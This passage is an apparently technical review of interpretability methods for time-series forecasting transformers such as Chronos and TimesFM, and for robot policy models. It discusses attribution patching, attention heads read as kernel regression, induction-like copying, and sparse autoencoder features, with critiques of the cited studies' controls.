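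Another option is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors found there to correct the other estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) does this with a method called Guided-AP. It exactly patches a small, varied sample of components, then uses the remaining computing time to patch those with the largest estimates. It adds the sample's median error to the estimates it didn't check. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

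The method relies on the errors having the same sign. For a squared error and a linear response, they always do, because the missing term (Δy)² can't be negative. But this term varies between components, so adding the same constant to every estimate would be a crude correction, and the gradient of the forecast gives each component's term separately. Learned corrections can also increase the error. One version of Guided-AP, which carries over each component's average error from earlier prompts, cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion but raised it by 52% for one model on the Mary-and-John task.

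Researchers can test the approximation with little compute and no second derivatives. If it holds, the effect of two small interventions made together should equal the sum of their separate effects. *Transformer Field Theory* (Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, 2026) reports that effects add this way in GPT-2-style models within a limited range of intervention sizes, and it marks the end of that range as the point where they stop adding. On a forecaster, the researcher could apply half of a patch and check that the forecast moves half as far.

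### Robots with altered instructions

Wulff and Cangelosi used both kinds of patching to find where the robot models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 use language. They sampled 10,000 time steps from LIBERO-10, a set of recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, and altered the written instruction in five ways. They patched the output of the attention block at each layer of the module that generates movements. Their measure M was the flow-matching loss, the squared error of the predicted velocity.

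| Change to the instruction | Example | Is the recorded action still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" | Yes |
| Broader term | "apple" becomes "fruit" | Yes, unless another object also fits |
| Reversed direction | "left" becomes "right" | No |
| Object not in the scene | "mug" becomes "violin" | No action is correct |
| Empty instruction | | Unclear |

Reversing a direction in the instruction affected both models strongly, while using a synonym or naming an absent object affected them much less. In GR00T, these two weaker changes had almost the same effect. GR00T was sensitive mainly in its early layers, while π0.5 responded in its earliest layers and again in some later ones. For language, the sample is effectively smaller than 10,000, because the ten tasks supply only about ten instructions, and not all of them contain a direction to reverse.

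In GR00T, the gradient estimates tracked exact patching closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under reversed directions, several of π0.5's layers had estimates close to zero but large negative effects when patched. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, so they explain only part of the mismatch.

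The squared loss probably doesn't explain this failure on its own. Wulff and Cangelosi take the gradient in the corrupted run, where the squared loss tends to make estimates too large, as in the forecast that moved from 11 to 15, but in π0.5 the estimates were mostly too small. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate in the later layers, which fits the language-model results. Even the correlation of 0.946 is weaker support than it looks, because correlation ignores scale. It would be 1 if every estimate were double the real effect.

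The choice of target is a more serious limitation. Wulff and Cangelosi score every prediction against the original demonstration, even after reversing the instruction. Suppose the demonstration moves the arm left, to −1, and the altered instruction asks for the right, at +1. A robot that obeys has a squared error of 4, but so does one that moves further left, to −3. A robot that ignores the change has no error. The loss therefore shows that the word "right" influenced the movement, but not whether the robot understood it. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge this and propose new targets for instructions whose meaning changes. The normalised score would also help, since it compares the patched movement with the model's own two movements and requires no demonstration.

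The same loss makes the late-layer results hard to interpret. Some of the final layers in both models had negative effects, and Wulff and Cangelosi suggest self-repair as the cause, with the corrupted instruction sometimes bringing the model closer to the demonstration. But the paper is inconsistent about what a negative effect means. Its formula subtracts the corrupted run's loss from the patched run's, so a negative value means that restoring the clean activation reduced the loss, as expected. The discussion treats a negative value as surprising. If the discussion is right and restoring the clean activation raised the loss, the mismatch that Kim and Kim describe explains this more simply than self-repair does, because a clean vector can raise the loss when patched into a late layer of a corrupted run.

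### Interactions that single patches miss

Patching one component at a time measures its effect while the rest of the network is in one particular condition. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether that effect stays the same once an earlier component changes. Suppose component A feeds component B. Their test needs four outputs, with each component either left at its clean value or replaced:

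T = Y(both replaced) − Y(only A replaced) − Y(only B replaced) + Y(neither replaced)

Suppose the forecast is 15 degrees with neither component replaced, 13 with only A replaced, and 14 with only B replaced. If the effects add, replacing both should give 12. If it gives 8, T is −4, and the effect of replacing B depends on whether A is also replaced. Ordinary patching can't measure T because it never replaces both components, and when it replaces A, it lets B recompute, while the test holds B at its clean output.

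The number of undetectable interactions grows with the number of components. A cubic formula for how two components, A and B, jointly affect the output has ten coefficients. If B responds linearly to A, single patches can determine only seven independent combinations of these coefficients, which leaves 30% of the possibilities untested. With five components, the untested share rises to 71.4%.

Kadu and colleagues measured T directly in only one circuit, where the interaction was small. They used attention heads that help GPT-2 Small complete the Mary-and-John sentences, and held the later head's output fixed at chosen values. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17.4%. A repeat with 24 new prompts also found small interactions on average. The test doesn't measure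 how the earlier head changes the later head's output, and a result for a few heads in a small language model is weak evidence about forecasters.

The test works on any model with a numeric output, as long as Y is the output and not its squared error. Squaring the error produces a cross term, which would appear as an interaction even when two effects on the forecast add exactly.

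## Attention and copying when inputs are real numbers

After researchers use patching to find an important attention head, they usually look at where it attends. At each position, the head computes a query vector q from the residual stream. It also computes a key k_i and a value v_i for every position i that it can attend to. The attention weights w_i are the softmax of the scores q·k_i/√d, where d is the dimension of q and k_i, and the head outputs the weighted average of the v_i.

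The calculation of attention weights doesn't involve the output head, so it is the same in a forecaster as in a language model. But a plot of the weights is easier to read in a language model, because each position holds a word or part of one.

### What a position holds

In Chronos, each position holds one measurement, rounded to a bin. In most other forecasting models, it holds a patch of several values, such as 16 in Chronos-Bolt and 32 in TimesFM. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, 2026) gives patch sizes of 64 for Toto and 8 for MOMENT, although Bao and colleagues list 32 for Toto. With hourly data, a 64-value patch covers more than two and a half days, so a high attention weight on it doesn't show whether the head used the trend, the daily cycle or a single spike.

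The period of a series may also not be a whole number of patches. If a series has a daily cycle and each patch covers 16 hours, successive patches start at midnight, 4 pm, 8 am and then midnight again. No position holds the same hours as the current patch from one day earlier, and the nearest match is two days back. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, warn that such misalignment can distort the period the network receives.

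*StarEmbed* (2025) compared attention maps from Chronos and Moirai on the brightness of variable stars over time. Attention in Chronos was concentrated on the brightest and dimmest moments. In Moirai, which groups the input into patches of 16 time steps, attention was almost even or fell more on unremarkable stretches. The paper attributes this difference to the patches. However, its maps average all the heads in a layer, which could hide a single focused head, and the two models also differ in other ways.

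Patches are probably not the whole explanation. Yu and colleagues trained a Chronos-Bolt with a patch size of 1, and its attention was still more spread out than that of Chronos. They attribute this to how the models turn numbers into vectors. Chronos learns a separate vector for each bin, and the vectors of neighbouring bins point in quite different directions, so the vectors an attention head receives for 15.0 and 15.1 degrees are less similar than in Chronos-Bolt.

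### From exact to approximate matches

Much of what researchers know about copying in language models concerns induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them with the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If "Granny Susie" appears early in a text and "Granny" appears again, an induction head raises the score of "Susie" as the next word. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies information about "Granny" into the position of "Susie", and a head in the second layer can then match the new "Granny" to that position.

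*HeadMem* (2026) found that the heads language models use to retrieve facts from long texts match by token identity. They look up the question's own tokens and miss evidence that shares no token with the question.

In a temperature series, a single matching value is weak evidence of what comes next, because 15 degrees can occur in the morning as the air warms and again in the evening as it cools. A useful match has to cover several consecutive values, and such a run rarely repeats exactly. A numeric version of the induction head therefore has to accept approximate matches.

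Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, wrote such a rule as an explicit algorithm. It takes the last D values of the series, finds the earlier stretch with the smallest Euclidean distance to them, and copies whatever followed. Suppose D is 2 and the series is

12, 15, 18, 14, 11, 12.2, 15.1

The closest earlier match to (12.2, 15.1) is (12, 15), at a distance of 0.22, so the forecast begins with 18, 14, 11. When a forecasting model repeats a stretch of its input as its forecast, the behaviour is called context parroting.

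Matches improve as the input gets longer. In a chaotic system whose trajectory fills a two-dimensional surface, four times as much history halves the typical distance to the best match. So an attention head that matches approximately may seem to work poorly on a short series because the series contains no close match.

Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads together could produce parroting, but they didn't examine a model's internals. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) show that transformers can learn the induction circuit from continuous inputs. They trained small transformers on sequences of random vectors in which the last vector is a noisy version of one earlier vector. The model has to output a fixed linear function of the vector that followed that earlier vector. The task has no vocabulary, and the training loss is squared error.

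The models' error stayed level, then dropped sharply. At the same moment, heads in the first layer began attending to the previous position, and heads in the second layer began attending to the position after the match. One-layer models never solved the task. Gonon and colleagues measure the second kind of head by its attention weight on the position after the match, which is 1 for a perfect head and about 1/T for a head that spreads attention evenly over T positions. This score can be computed without tokens, provided the position of the match is known.

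The right match is easier to find in this task than in forecasting, because the task's vectors are independent of one another. In a smooth series, the moments just before and after the best match fit nearly as well, so a head will tend to spread its attention over all of them.

### Attention as kernel regression

Spreading attention over similar earlier moments gives a weighted average of what followed them, which is close to an old statistical method. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) gives a formula for a generalised induction head of this kind. The head compares the latest few vectors with each earlier stretch, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and averages the vectors that came next using those weights.

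Bao and colleagues apply the idea to attention heads in general. The derivation starts from the squared distance between a query and a key:

|q − k_i|² = |q|² + |k_i|² − 2 q·k_i

Rearranging gives the dot product:

q·k_i = ½ (|q|² + |k_i|² − |q − k_i|²)

Let τ = √d. Each attention weight is proportional to exp(q·k_i/τ), which now splits into three factors:

exp(|q|²/2τ) · exp(|k_i|²/2τ) · exp(−|q − k_i|²/2τ)

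The first factor is the same for every position, so it cancels in the softmax. If all keys have the same length, the second cancels too, leaving

w_i = exp(−|q − k_i|²/2τ) / Σ_j exp(−|q − k_j|²/2τ)

The weights fall off with distance along a bell curve. Averaging the v_i with these weights is Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging the values from past cases, giving more weight to cases similar to the current one.

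For example, let τ = 1 and q = (1, 0), and suppose the head can attend to three past moments with the values 16, 15 and 10 degrees.

| Key | Squared distance from q | Weight | Value carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.57 | 16 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.35 | 15 |
| (−1, 0) | 4 | 0.08 | 10 |

The output is 15.2 degrees, and the two most similar moments contribute most of it. Similarity here is between the network's internal states, which may encode the hour or the recent trend as well as the temperature.

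The three keys all have length 1. Bao and colleagues call the equal-length assumption unrealistic for models that don't normalise their queries and keys. When key lengths differ, the second factor, exp(|k_i|²/2τ), gives longer keys more weight. Doubling the second key to (1, 1.73) would increase its squared distance from q from 1 to 3, but its dot product with q would be 1, the same as for the exact match, so both would get a weight of 0.47. At three times its original length, it would get more weight than the exact match.

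Large measurements may often produce long keys. Yu and colleagues found that Chronos-Bolt turns large values into long vectors, while Chronos treats large and small values more evenly. The normalisation before each attention block should remove some of this difference, but they found that parts of a series far from zero still contaminated the encoding of parts near zero. A researcher who sees a head attending to demand peaks should therefore check the key lengths before concluding that the peaks resemble the present moment. Rescaling the keys to equal length and recomputing the weights would show how much of the attention pattern depends on similarity.

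### Sharp and diffuse heads in Chronos

A kernel can be narrow, so that only the closest matches count, or so wide that the head averages almost everything. Bao and colleagues measured this in Chronos using the entropy of the attention weights in its 144 cross-attention heads, through which the decoder reads the encoded past. Low-entropy heads, which they call sharp, often show a diagonal band in a plot of forecast steps against past steps. Each time the forecast advances by one hour, the focus of attention does too, as it should if the head is copying a stretch of the past. High-entropy heads, which they call diffuse, spread their weight widely.

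Removing the most diffuse 32% of heads, about 46 of them, left the parroted forecast in the example intact. By contrast, the collapsed Chronos forecasts described earlier lost their structure after the removal of a single sharp head. The examples were a monthly economic-type benchmark series and a chaotic system.

Removing one sharp head does not always ruin a forecast. On a daily solar series, Chronos forecasts a nearly flat line, and it still did so after a sharp head was removed. On a weekly series from another dataset, Bao and colleagues removed six sharp heads before showing a collapse. All of this evidence is plots of individual forecasts, so it shows that removing a sharp head can destroy a forecast, but not how often this happens.

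How sharply a head attends also depends on the series. In 21 days of hourly data with an exactly repeating daily cycle, a head that matches the hour exactly would spread its attention equally over 21 positions. Its entropy would be ln 21, or 3.0, about half the maximum of 6.2 for 504 positions. A head that always attends to the same position, whatever the forecast step, would have an entropy of zero.

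Bao and colleagues gave a small version of Chronos-Bolt 2,048 values from a chaotic system, which the model reads as 128 patches plus a register token that holds no data. Many of the sharpest (lowest-entropy) heads attended to one fixed patch, the register token, or both, while the heads with a diagonal band were more diffuse. In one layer, removing the band-shaped head or a head that attended to the register token hurt performance most, while removing the other fixed-position heads had little effect. For patched models, then, a diagonal band is better evidence of copying than low entropy.

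### Choosing heads from their weights alone

Computing entropy requires running the model on data. For the heaviest ablations described earlier, Bao and colleagues instead ranked heads using only the matrix M, which combines a head's query and key projections. The head's score for two states is h_qᵀ M h_i. A singular value decomposition splits M into directions, each with a strength σ_j. Apart from the correction for key length, each direction acts as a bell curve with width 1/√σ_j, so a strength of 4 gives a width of 0.5 and a strength of 0.25 gives a width of 2.

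The stable rank measures how many directions matter:

stable rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

where σ_1 is the largest strength. Four equal strengths give a stable rank of 4, while strengths of 4, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.19. Bao and colleagues expect heads with a high stable rank to do weakly structured smoothing and heads with a low one to be more specialised, so they tried removing the high-ranked heads first.

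Stable rank is only loosely related to sharpness because it ignores scale. Strengths of 4 and 1 have the same stable rank as strengths of 0.4 and 0.1, but the width along the main direction is 0.5 for the first pair and 1.6 for the second.

Their score for a layer, heads@1pp, is the smallest number of heads that must be kept for the error to stay within 1% of the original when the rest are zeroed in ranked order. A score of 0 means every head in the layer can be zeroed. In TimesFM 2.5, they cut each layer from 7 to 13 down to its score, which removed about 90 of the 112 heads in those layers, and also removed two MLPs. The forecasts kept their seasonal shape. When they instead kept the same number of heads at random, the forecasts in their examples lost that shape.

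This comparison favours the stable-rank method, because Bao and colleagues chose the number of heads to suit its ordering. They also tried both directions, high to low and low to high, and marked the better one for each layer. Suppose a layer has 16 heads, only one of which is essential, and the ranking contains no information about which. In the better direction, keeping an average of 4.5 heads would be enough to include the essential one, but a random choice of that many would include it only 28% of the time. A fairer test would compute heads@1pp for many random orderings, also in both directions. *HeadMem* compared its selection with a distribution of random ones. Masking its 64 top-ranked heads in Llama cut a retrieval score to 7.1, lower than the score after masking any of ten random sets of 64, for which the median was 48.2.

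Bao and colleagues acknowledge several limits. In several of the most removable layers, it worked better to remove high-ranked heads first, but they found no consistent trend with depth. A ranking based only on weights cannot account for the key-length correction, because that correction depends on the data. Their theorem linking sharp attention to the largest σ_j applies only to encoder-decoder models such as Chronos, although the ranking also seemed useful in other models.

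The theorem also assumes that each query has one clearly best match. The share of attention that goes to other positions is at most (C − 1)·exp(−gap), where C is the number of positions and the gap is the best score minus the second-best. With 512 positions, a gap of 10 guarantees that the best match gets at least 97% of the attention. With a gap of 5, the bound is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Gaps will often be small in smooth or periodic series, which have many near-equal matches.

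### Are the sharp heads induction heads?

In an appendix, Bao and colleagues ran the standard language-model test for induction heads on Chronos. They picked 32 random bins near the middle of the number line, repeated the sequence four times, and let the model continue it. To count as an induction head, a head had to put at least 30% of its attention on the most recent earlier occurrence of the current bin. Its direct contribution to the correct bin's logit also had to be at least two standard deviations above its average contribution across all bins.

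Twelve of the 144 heads counted as induction heads, and ten counted as sharp. Two heads were in both groups, which is 16.7% of the induction heads and 20% of the sharp ones. Bao and colleagues call this overlap better than random, but the evidence is weak, because two groups of these sizes chosen at random would share two or more heads about 20% of the time. With looser thresholds, 50% to 60% of induction heads were also sharp, while the share of sharp heads that were induction heads stayed near 20%.

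They conclude that forecasters may perform induction in a way this test doesn't measure, since sharp heads that fail it still appear to copy patterns in real series. The scoring could explain part of the mismatch. According to the appendix, the score counts attention to a token's earlier occurrence, whereas the usual induction score counts attention to the position after it. Attention to either position can support copying in Chronos, because its encoder attends in both directions, so the state at one position can include information about the next. Counting both positions would be a simple improvement.

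Random bins are also unlike the smooth series forecasters train on, so a head that matches slopes or shapes might not respond to them. Bao and colleagues excluded the other models because those read patches instead of bins. A version of the test for patched models could repeat a smooth random curve with a little noise. The patches line up if the repeat length is a multiple of the patch size. Shifting the repeat by half a patch would test whether the head can still find the match when they don't line up.

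### What carries over, and a control for copying

| Analysis of attention | Does it need tokens? | Use on a numeric model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the weights | No | Compare heads on the same series, since exact repeats raise it |
| Attention to the previous position | No | Unchanged, but one position may cover 32 hours |
| Diagonal band | No | Convert patches to hours before reading off the lag |
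| Reading the attended words | Yes | Plot the attended stretch and compare it with others the head ignored |
| Repeated random tokens | Yes | Repeat a smooth curve with noise |
| Effect on the copied token's logit | Yes, or bins | Change the value after the match and measure the forecast |

Copying is hard to identify in a periodic series. If every day looks alike, a model produces the same forecast whether it copies last Tuesday, repeats yesterday or averages the past three weeks. In an attention plot, a single diagonal band at a lag of 24 hours would fit a model that repeats yesterday, and a single band at a longer lag would fit one that copies an earlier day. Several parallel bands would fit one that averages over many days.

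The explanations lead to different predictions when one day differs from the others. Suppose a forecasting model receives 20 days of hourly temperatures. A researcher raises the 3 pm temperature on one of those days by 2 degrees, then checks the model's forecast for 3 pm tomorrow.

| What the model does | Change in tomorrow's 3 pm forecast |
|---|---|
| Copies the best-matching day | +2 degrees if the edit is in the copied stretch, otherwise 0 |
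| Repeats yesterday | +2 degrees if the edit was to yesterday, otherwise 0 |
| Averages all 20 days | +0.1 degrees whichever day the edit was to |

To separate the first two, the series needs a best match that isn't yesterday, for instance because the weather has just changed.

Yu and colleagues built a sine wave whose swings grow until the middle and then shrink. Copying gives the wrong forecast on this series because the last cycle closely resembles an early one that was followed by larger swings, while the correct forecast has smaller ones. Chronos attended to the early match and wrongly forecast growing swings. Chronos-Bolt attended mostly to recent cycles and did much better. When the swings only shrank, leaving no misleading match, Chronos also attended to recent cycles and got the trend right. Zhang and Gilpin likewise found that Chronos beat their copying algorithm when the input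 was short, so it has strategies besides copying.

Their algorithm can serve as a reference in such tests. On series where it disagrees with the seasonal average, the researcher can measure whether the model's forecast is closer to the algorithm's output or to the average, before and after removing a head. If the head is responsible for copying, removing it should move the forecast away from the algorithm's output and make the forecast respond less to the edited 3 pm value. Removing other heads with equally large outputs should have neither effect.

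## Sparse features without words to label them

An attention head or MLP can contribute to several computations at once. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are smaller pieces, which researchers can label, remove or amplify one at a time. Training an SAE requires neither a vocabulary nor an output head. Language matters afterwards, when researchers work out what a feature represents.

### How a TopK SAE learns its features

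Mishra trained a common type, the TopK SAE, on Chronos-T5-Large. For an activation x it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds the results to a constant vector, b_dec. In Mishra's SAEs, the activation has 1,024 numbers, the dictionary has 8,192 features, and k is 64. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over 50,000 steps to reduce the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂.

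Suppose an SAE for the temperature forecaster has three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). It has no offsets, scores each feature by its dot product with the state, and keeps only the highest score. If the final state is (4, 3), the scores are 4, 3 and 5, so the reconstruction is 5 × (0.8, 0.6), which is exactly (4, 3). If another input's final state is (4, 5), the scores are 4, 5 and 6.2, and the reconstruction is (4.96, 3.72). The head then outputs 16.2 degrees instead of the 13 it would output from the original state.

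Squared reconstruction error weights every direction in the state equally, although a numeric head may use only one. If a final state has 4,096 dimensions and varies equally in all directions, the one the head uses accounts for 1/4,096 of the variance. An SAE could lose the entire forecast and still explain 99.98% of the variance. A researcher therefore has to run the model on the reconstructed state and compare its forecast with the original.

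### Labelling a feature

Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, describes one feature in GPT-2 Small as "references to the concept of time and clocks". A language model wrote that description. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) uses such annotations to help choose which features to steer in the language model Gemma 3.

The examples that most strongly activate a forecasting model's feature are charts, and a chart that rises, peaks at midday and has little noise would fit at least three labels. To help separate these labels, a researcher can generate many synthetic series with known slopes, periods and noise levels, then check which of these properties correlates with the feature's activation.

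Features can still be labeled in words if the input variables have names. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, studied networks that read 48 hours of intensive-care records and predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as death in hospital. Each feature has weights on a few clinical variables and up to four time windows. A language model writes a label for the feature from these weights and windows and from the raw values in the examples that activate it most strongly. Four clinicians gave the features average plausibility ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 on a Likert scale. A plausible label can still be wrong, however. A stricter test would be to predict from the label alone which new patients activate the feature.

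### Reading a feature's effect

In a language model, multiplying a feature's direction d by the unembedding shows which tokens the feature promotes. With a scalar head, the same multiplication gives one number, w·d. For the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the temperature forecaster, w·d = 2×0.8 − 1×0.6 = 1, so each unit of the feature adds 1 degree. This is the feature's direct effect, but it describes the feature poorly, because separate features for summer, midday and clear skies could all add 1 degree.

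A linear head that forecasts 64 hours gives 64 numbers for each feature, which the researcher can plot as a curve. If the curve is positive every afternoon and negative every night, the feature strengthens the daily cycle. This curve is the closest numeric equivalent to a list of promoted tokens.

Like direct attribution, the projection misses any effect a feature has through later layers. Features in Chronos's encoder reach the output only through the decoder, so the researcher has to change a feature's coefficient, run the rest of the model and see how the forecast changes. Language-model researchers call this steering.

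### Features for quantities that vary by degree

Researchers often treat a language feature as a concept that is either present or absent. A trend, however, has a slope that can take any value, and an SAE can encode the slope in several ways.

A feature might respond to steepness in either direction. For slopes of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, its activations would be 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Their correlation with the slope is zero, although the slope determines them. Liu and Xie found features of this kind in PatchTST (*TSAE*, 2026). Two of their examples had correlations of 0.74 and 0.72 with the absolute slope. A search that included only signed slope could have missed both.

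An SAE can also use many features to represent one quantity. Suppose a model encodes the hour as a point on a circle, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the largest squared error is 14.6% of the vector's squared length. With 24 directions, it is 1.7%. The larger dictionary is more accurate, but its features all represent parts of the same circle, so the number of features is not a reliable measure of how many concepts a numeric model encodes.

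Sparsity can also distort a feature's size. Some SAEs use an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the coefficients to the loss. If the ideal coefficient for a single feature is a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a coefficient of 10 becomes 9.5 and a coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0, so weak trends disappear. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but they set a feature to zero whenever 64 others score higher, even if the quantity it tracks hasn't changed.

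### Features in Chronos-T5-Large

Mishra trained six separate SAEs, three in the encoder (at blocks 5, 11 and 23, the last) and three in the decoder. Mishra labeled each feature with the synthetic property it correlated with most, or "unknown" if no correlation reached a threshold. Of the 49,152 features, 17.2% got a label other than "unknown".

Mishra then removed encoder features one at a time and measured the change in CRPS on ETT, a benchmark of electricity-transformer data. The main runs used 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. A larger run at the last encoder block used 1,024 stretches and eight forecasts for each.

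| Extraction point | Features labelled | Most common label | Features removed singly | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder block 5 | 4.9% | High frequency | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Encoder block 11 | 25.8% | Upward level shift | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| Encoder block 23 | 59.8% | Seasonality | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| Encoder block 23, larger run | | | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |
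| Decoder block 11 | 3.1% | Low frequency | | | |
| Decoder block 11, cross-attention | 4.2% | Seasonality | | | |
| Decoder block 23 | 5.5% | Low volatility | | | |

All 392 removals raised CRPS. Mishra also removed features cumulatively. At block 11, removing 64 features raised CRPS from 2.61 to 25.32. At block 23, cumulative removal lowered it from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra concludes that the middle of the encoder detects abrupt changes and matters most, while the last block has the richest set of concepts but matters less.

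The share of labelled features is weak evidence of richness. At the three encoder blocks, 4.8%, 23.3% and 54.0% of features were active at all, close to the labelled shares of 4.9%, 25.8% and 59.8%. A feature that never fires can't correlate with anything, so the last block may have more labels mainly because more of its features fire.

The evidence for change detection also has a gap. A detector of abrupt changes should respond to both upward and downward shifts, but block 11 had 1,024 features labelled as upward level shifts and fewer than 10 labelled as downward ones. Chronos doesn't subtract a series' mean, so some of these features may respond to high values rather than to jumps. Mishra doesn't give the label of the feature with the effect of 38.61, so the only evidence linking level shifts to damage is that both are common in the same layer.

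An untrained model would be a useful control for the labels. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues that used SAEs to find seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. If a similar share of features could be labelled in a randomly initialised Chronos, the labels would describe the input series more than anything the model had learned.

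### Is every feature causally relevant?

Mishra takes the 392 positive results as proof that the model uses every tested feature and that the remaining features can't replace it. But the comparison changes two things at once. To remove a feature, Mishra sets its coefficient to zero, rebuilds the activation from the other features and runs the rest of the model on the result. The altered run therefore lacks the feature and also contains the SAE's reconstruction error. The stated baseline is the original run, which has neither change. The measured effect of removing feature j is thus a sum:

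[CRPS(reconstruction without j) − CRPS(reconstruction)] + [CRPS(reconstruction) − CRPS(original)]

Only the first bracket depends on the feature. In the three-feature example, the SAE reconstructs the state (4, 5) with its third feature alone. The other two features are already at zero, so removing either changes nothing. But the forecast from this reconstruction is 16.2 degrees instead of the original 13, so each inactive feature would appear to have an effect of 3.2 degrees.

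The larger run at block 23 looks like this example. Its 200 effects average 2.37 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A shared reconstruction error of about 2.37 would produce this pattern, whereas it would be surprising for 200 different features to be so nearly equal in importance. With that shared error, all 200 effects would be positive even if half of the features made forecasts slightly worse.

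Two other results support the same conclusion. CRPS went from 3.59 to 3.58 as Mishra removed up to 200 features together, although their separate effects add up to 474. If each feature made an irreplaceable contribution, removing them all should have made CRPS much worse. The cumulative curves also start at 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62 for the three encoder blocks. An unaltered model would have about the same CRPS whichever layer Mishra was about to change, so these starting values must already include some damage.

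If 3.59 is the error with the reconstruction in place, the original CRPS was about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.2, and the SAE alone roughly tripled it. The fall from 3.62 to 2.73 would then only partly reverse that increase, leaving the error far above the unaltered model's. The larger run didn't reproduce the fall. This is an inference from the published numbers. Mishra doesn't make it, and the paper reports no run with the reconstruction alone.

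The results from the earlier blocks are more reliable. Every point on a cumulative curve includes the same reconstruction, so the rise from 2.61 to 25.32 at block 11 can't come from reconstruction error alone, and some of those features probably matter. The size of any single effect is less certain, because the largest effect at block 23 was 11.65 in the small run but 2.44 in the larger run, which tested more features. The effect of 38.61 also comes from a small run, so it needs repeating.

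A control with a different baseline would settle whether reconstruction error explains Mishra's larger run. It runs the model on the full reconstruction, with no feature removed, and subtracts that CRPS instead of the original one. Liu and Xie define their ablation score this way and add a second control, which subtracts the feature's vector from the original activation so that reconstruction error never enters the model. Under either control, the 200 effects would stay clearly positive if Mishra is right and scatter around zero if reconstruction error explains them.

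Until someone runs this control, the 392 positive results are not good evidence against the redundancy that Bao and colleagues found when they removed whole components.

### SAEs designed for time series

Liu and Xie changed the SAE itself to suit forecasts of several variables. Their SAE has one set of features that all variables share and a smaller private set for each variable. It also separates the decision that a feature is present from the estimate of its size:

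z = 1[g(h) > 0] · m(h)

Here g is the gate, m is the size, and the first factor is 1 if the gate is open and 0 otherwise. The sparsity penalty applies to the gate, so unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't shrink the size. Another penalty discourages features from changing between neighbouring patches that look alike.

After the main training, Liu and Xie fine-tune the SAE with a term that compares forecasts:

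MSE(f(ĥ), f(h)) / Var(f(h))

where f is the rest of the forecaster, h the original state and ĥ its reconstruction. This addresses the risk that an SAE reconstructs most of the state and loses the part the head uses.

On three ETT datasets, the normalised forecast error after reconstruction was 4.3% to 26.4% lower with the new SAE than with the best of four standard SAEs. But only the new SAE was fine-tuned to preserve forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from its new structure. On ETTh1, its lead over the next-best SAE was also smaller than the standard deviation between training runs.

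Better reconstruction didn't make the features' meanings clearer. Liu and Xie compared each SAE's features with physical properties of the input, such as slope and volatility. On ETTh2, the average correlation was 0.571 for their SAE and 0.752 for a standard type called JumpReLU. Because these correlations use standardised scales, they can't be used to convert a feature's coefficient into physical units such as degrees per hour.

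About 205 to 251 of their features were active for each patch of 16 values in the three ETT datasets. When Liu and Xie kept only the 24 strongest per patch on ETTh1, neighbouring patches shared about 10 of them, compared with 7 or 8 for an L1 SAE. Explaining even one forecast would therefore require many labels, most of which apply only briefly.

To test whether labelled features affect forecasts, Liu and Xie paired each one with a feature that fired about as often but correlated less with a physical property. Removing the chosen shared features changed the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their partners. For private features, the ratio was 2.97 on ETTh1 but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two datasets. So correlation with a physical property predicted a larger effect for the shared features, but not reliably for the private ones.

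*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies an SAE to the input series rather than to the model's activations. The decoder turns the features back into a series, which becomes the forecaster's input. This works even for models available only through an online interface, and removing a feature produces an altered series that researchers can plot. The method shows how the forecast depends on patterns in the input, but it can't show which patterns the network represents internally.

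Their removal score, ‖f(x) − f(x̃⁻)‖², compares the original series x with a reconstruction x̃⁻ that lacks some features, so it has the same baseline problem as Mishra's. A higher score counts as better, which in principle rewards a poor reconstruction. This doesn't seem to explain their results, because the score fell from 2.12 to 1.31 on a synthetic dataset when they dropped the training penalty for changing the prediction.

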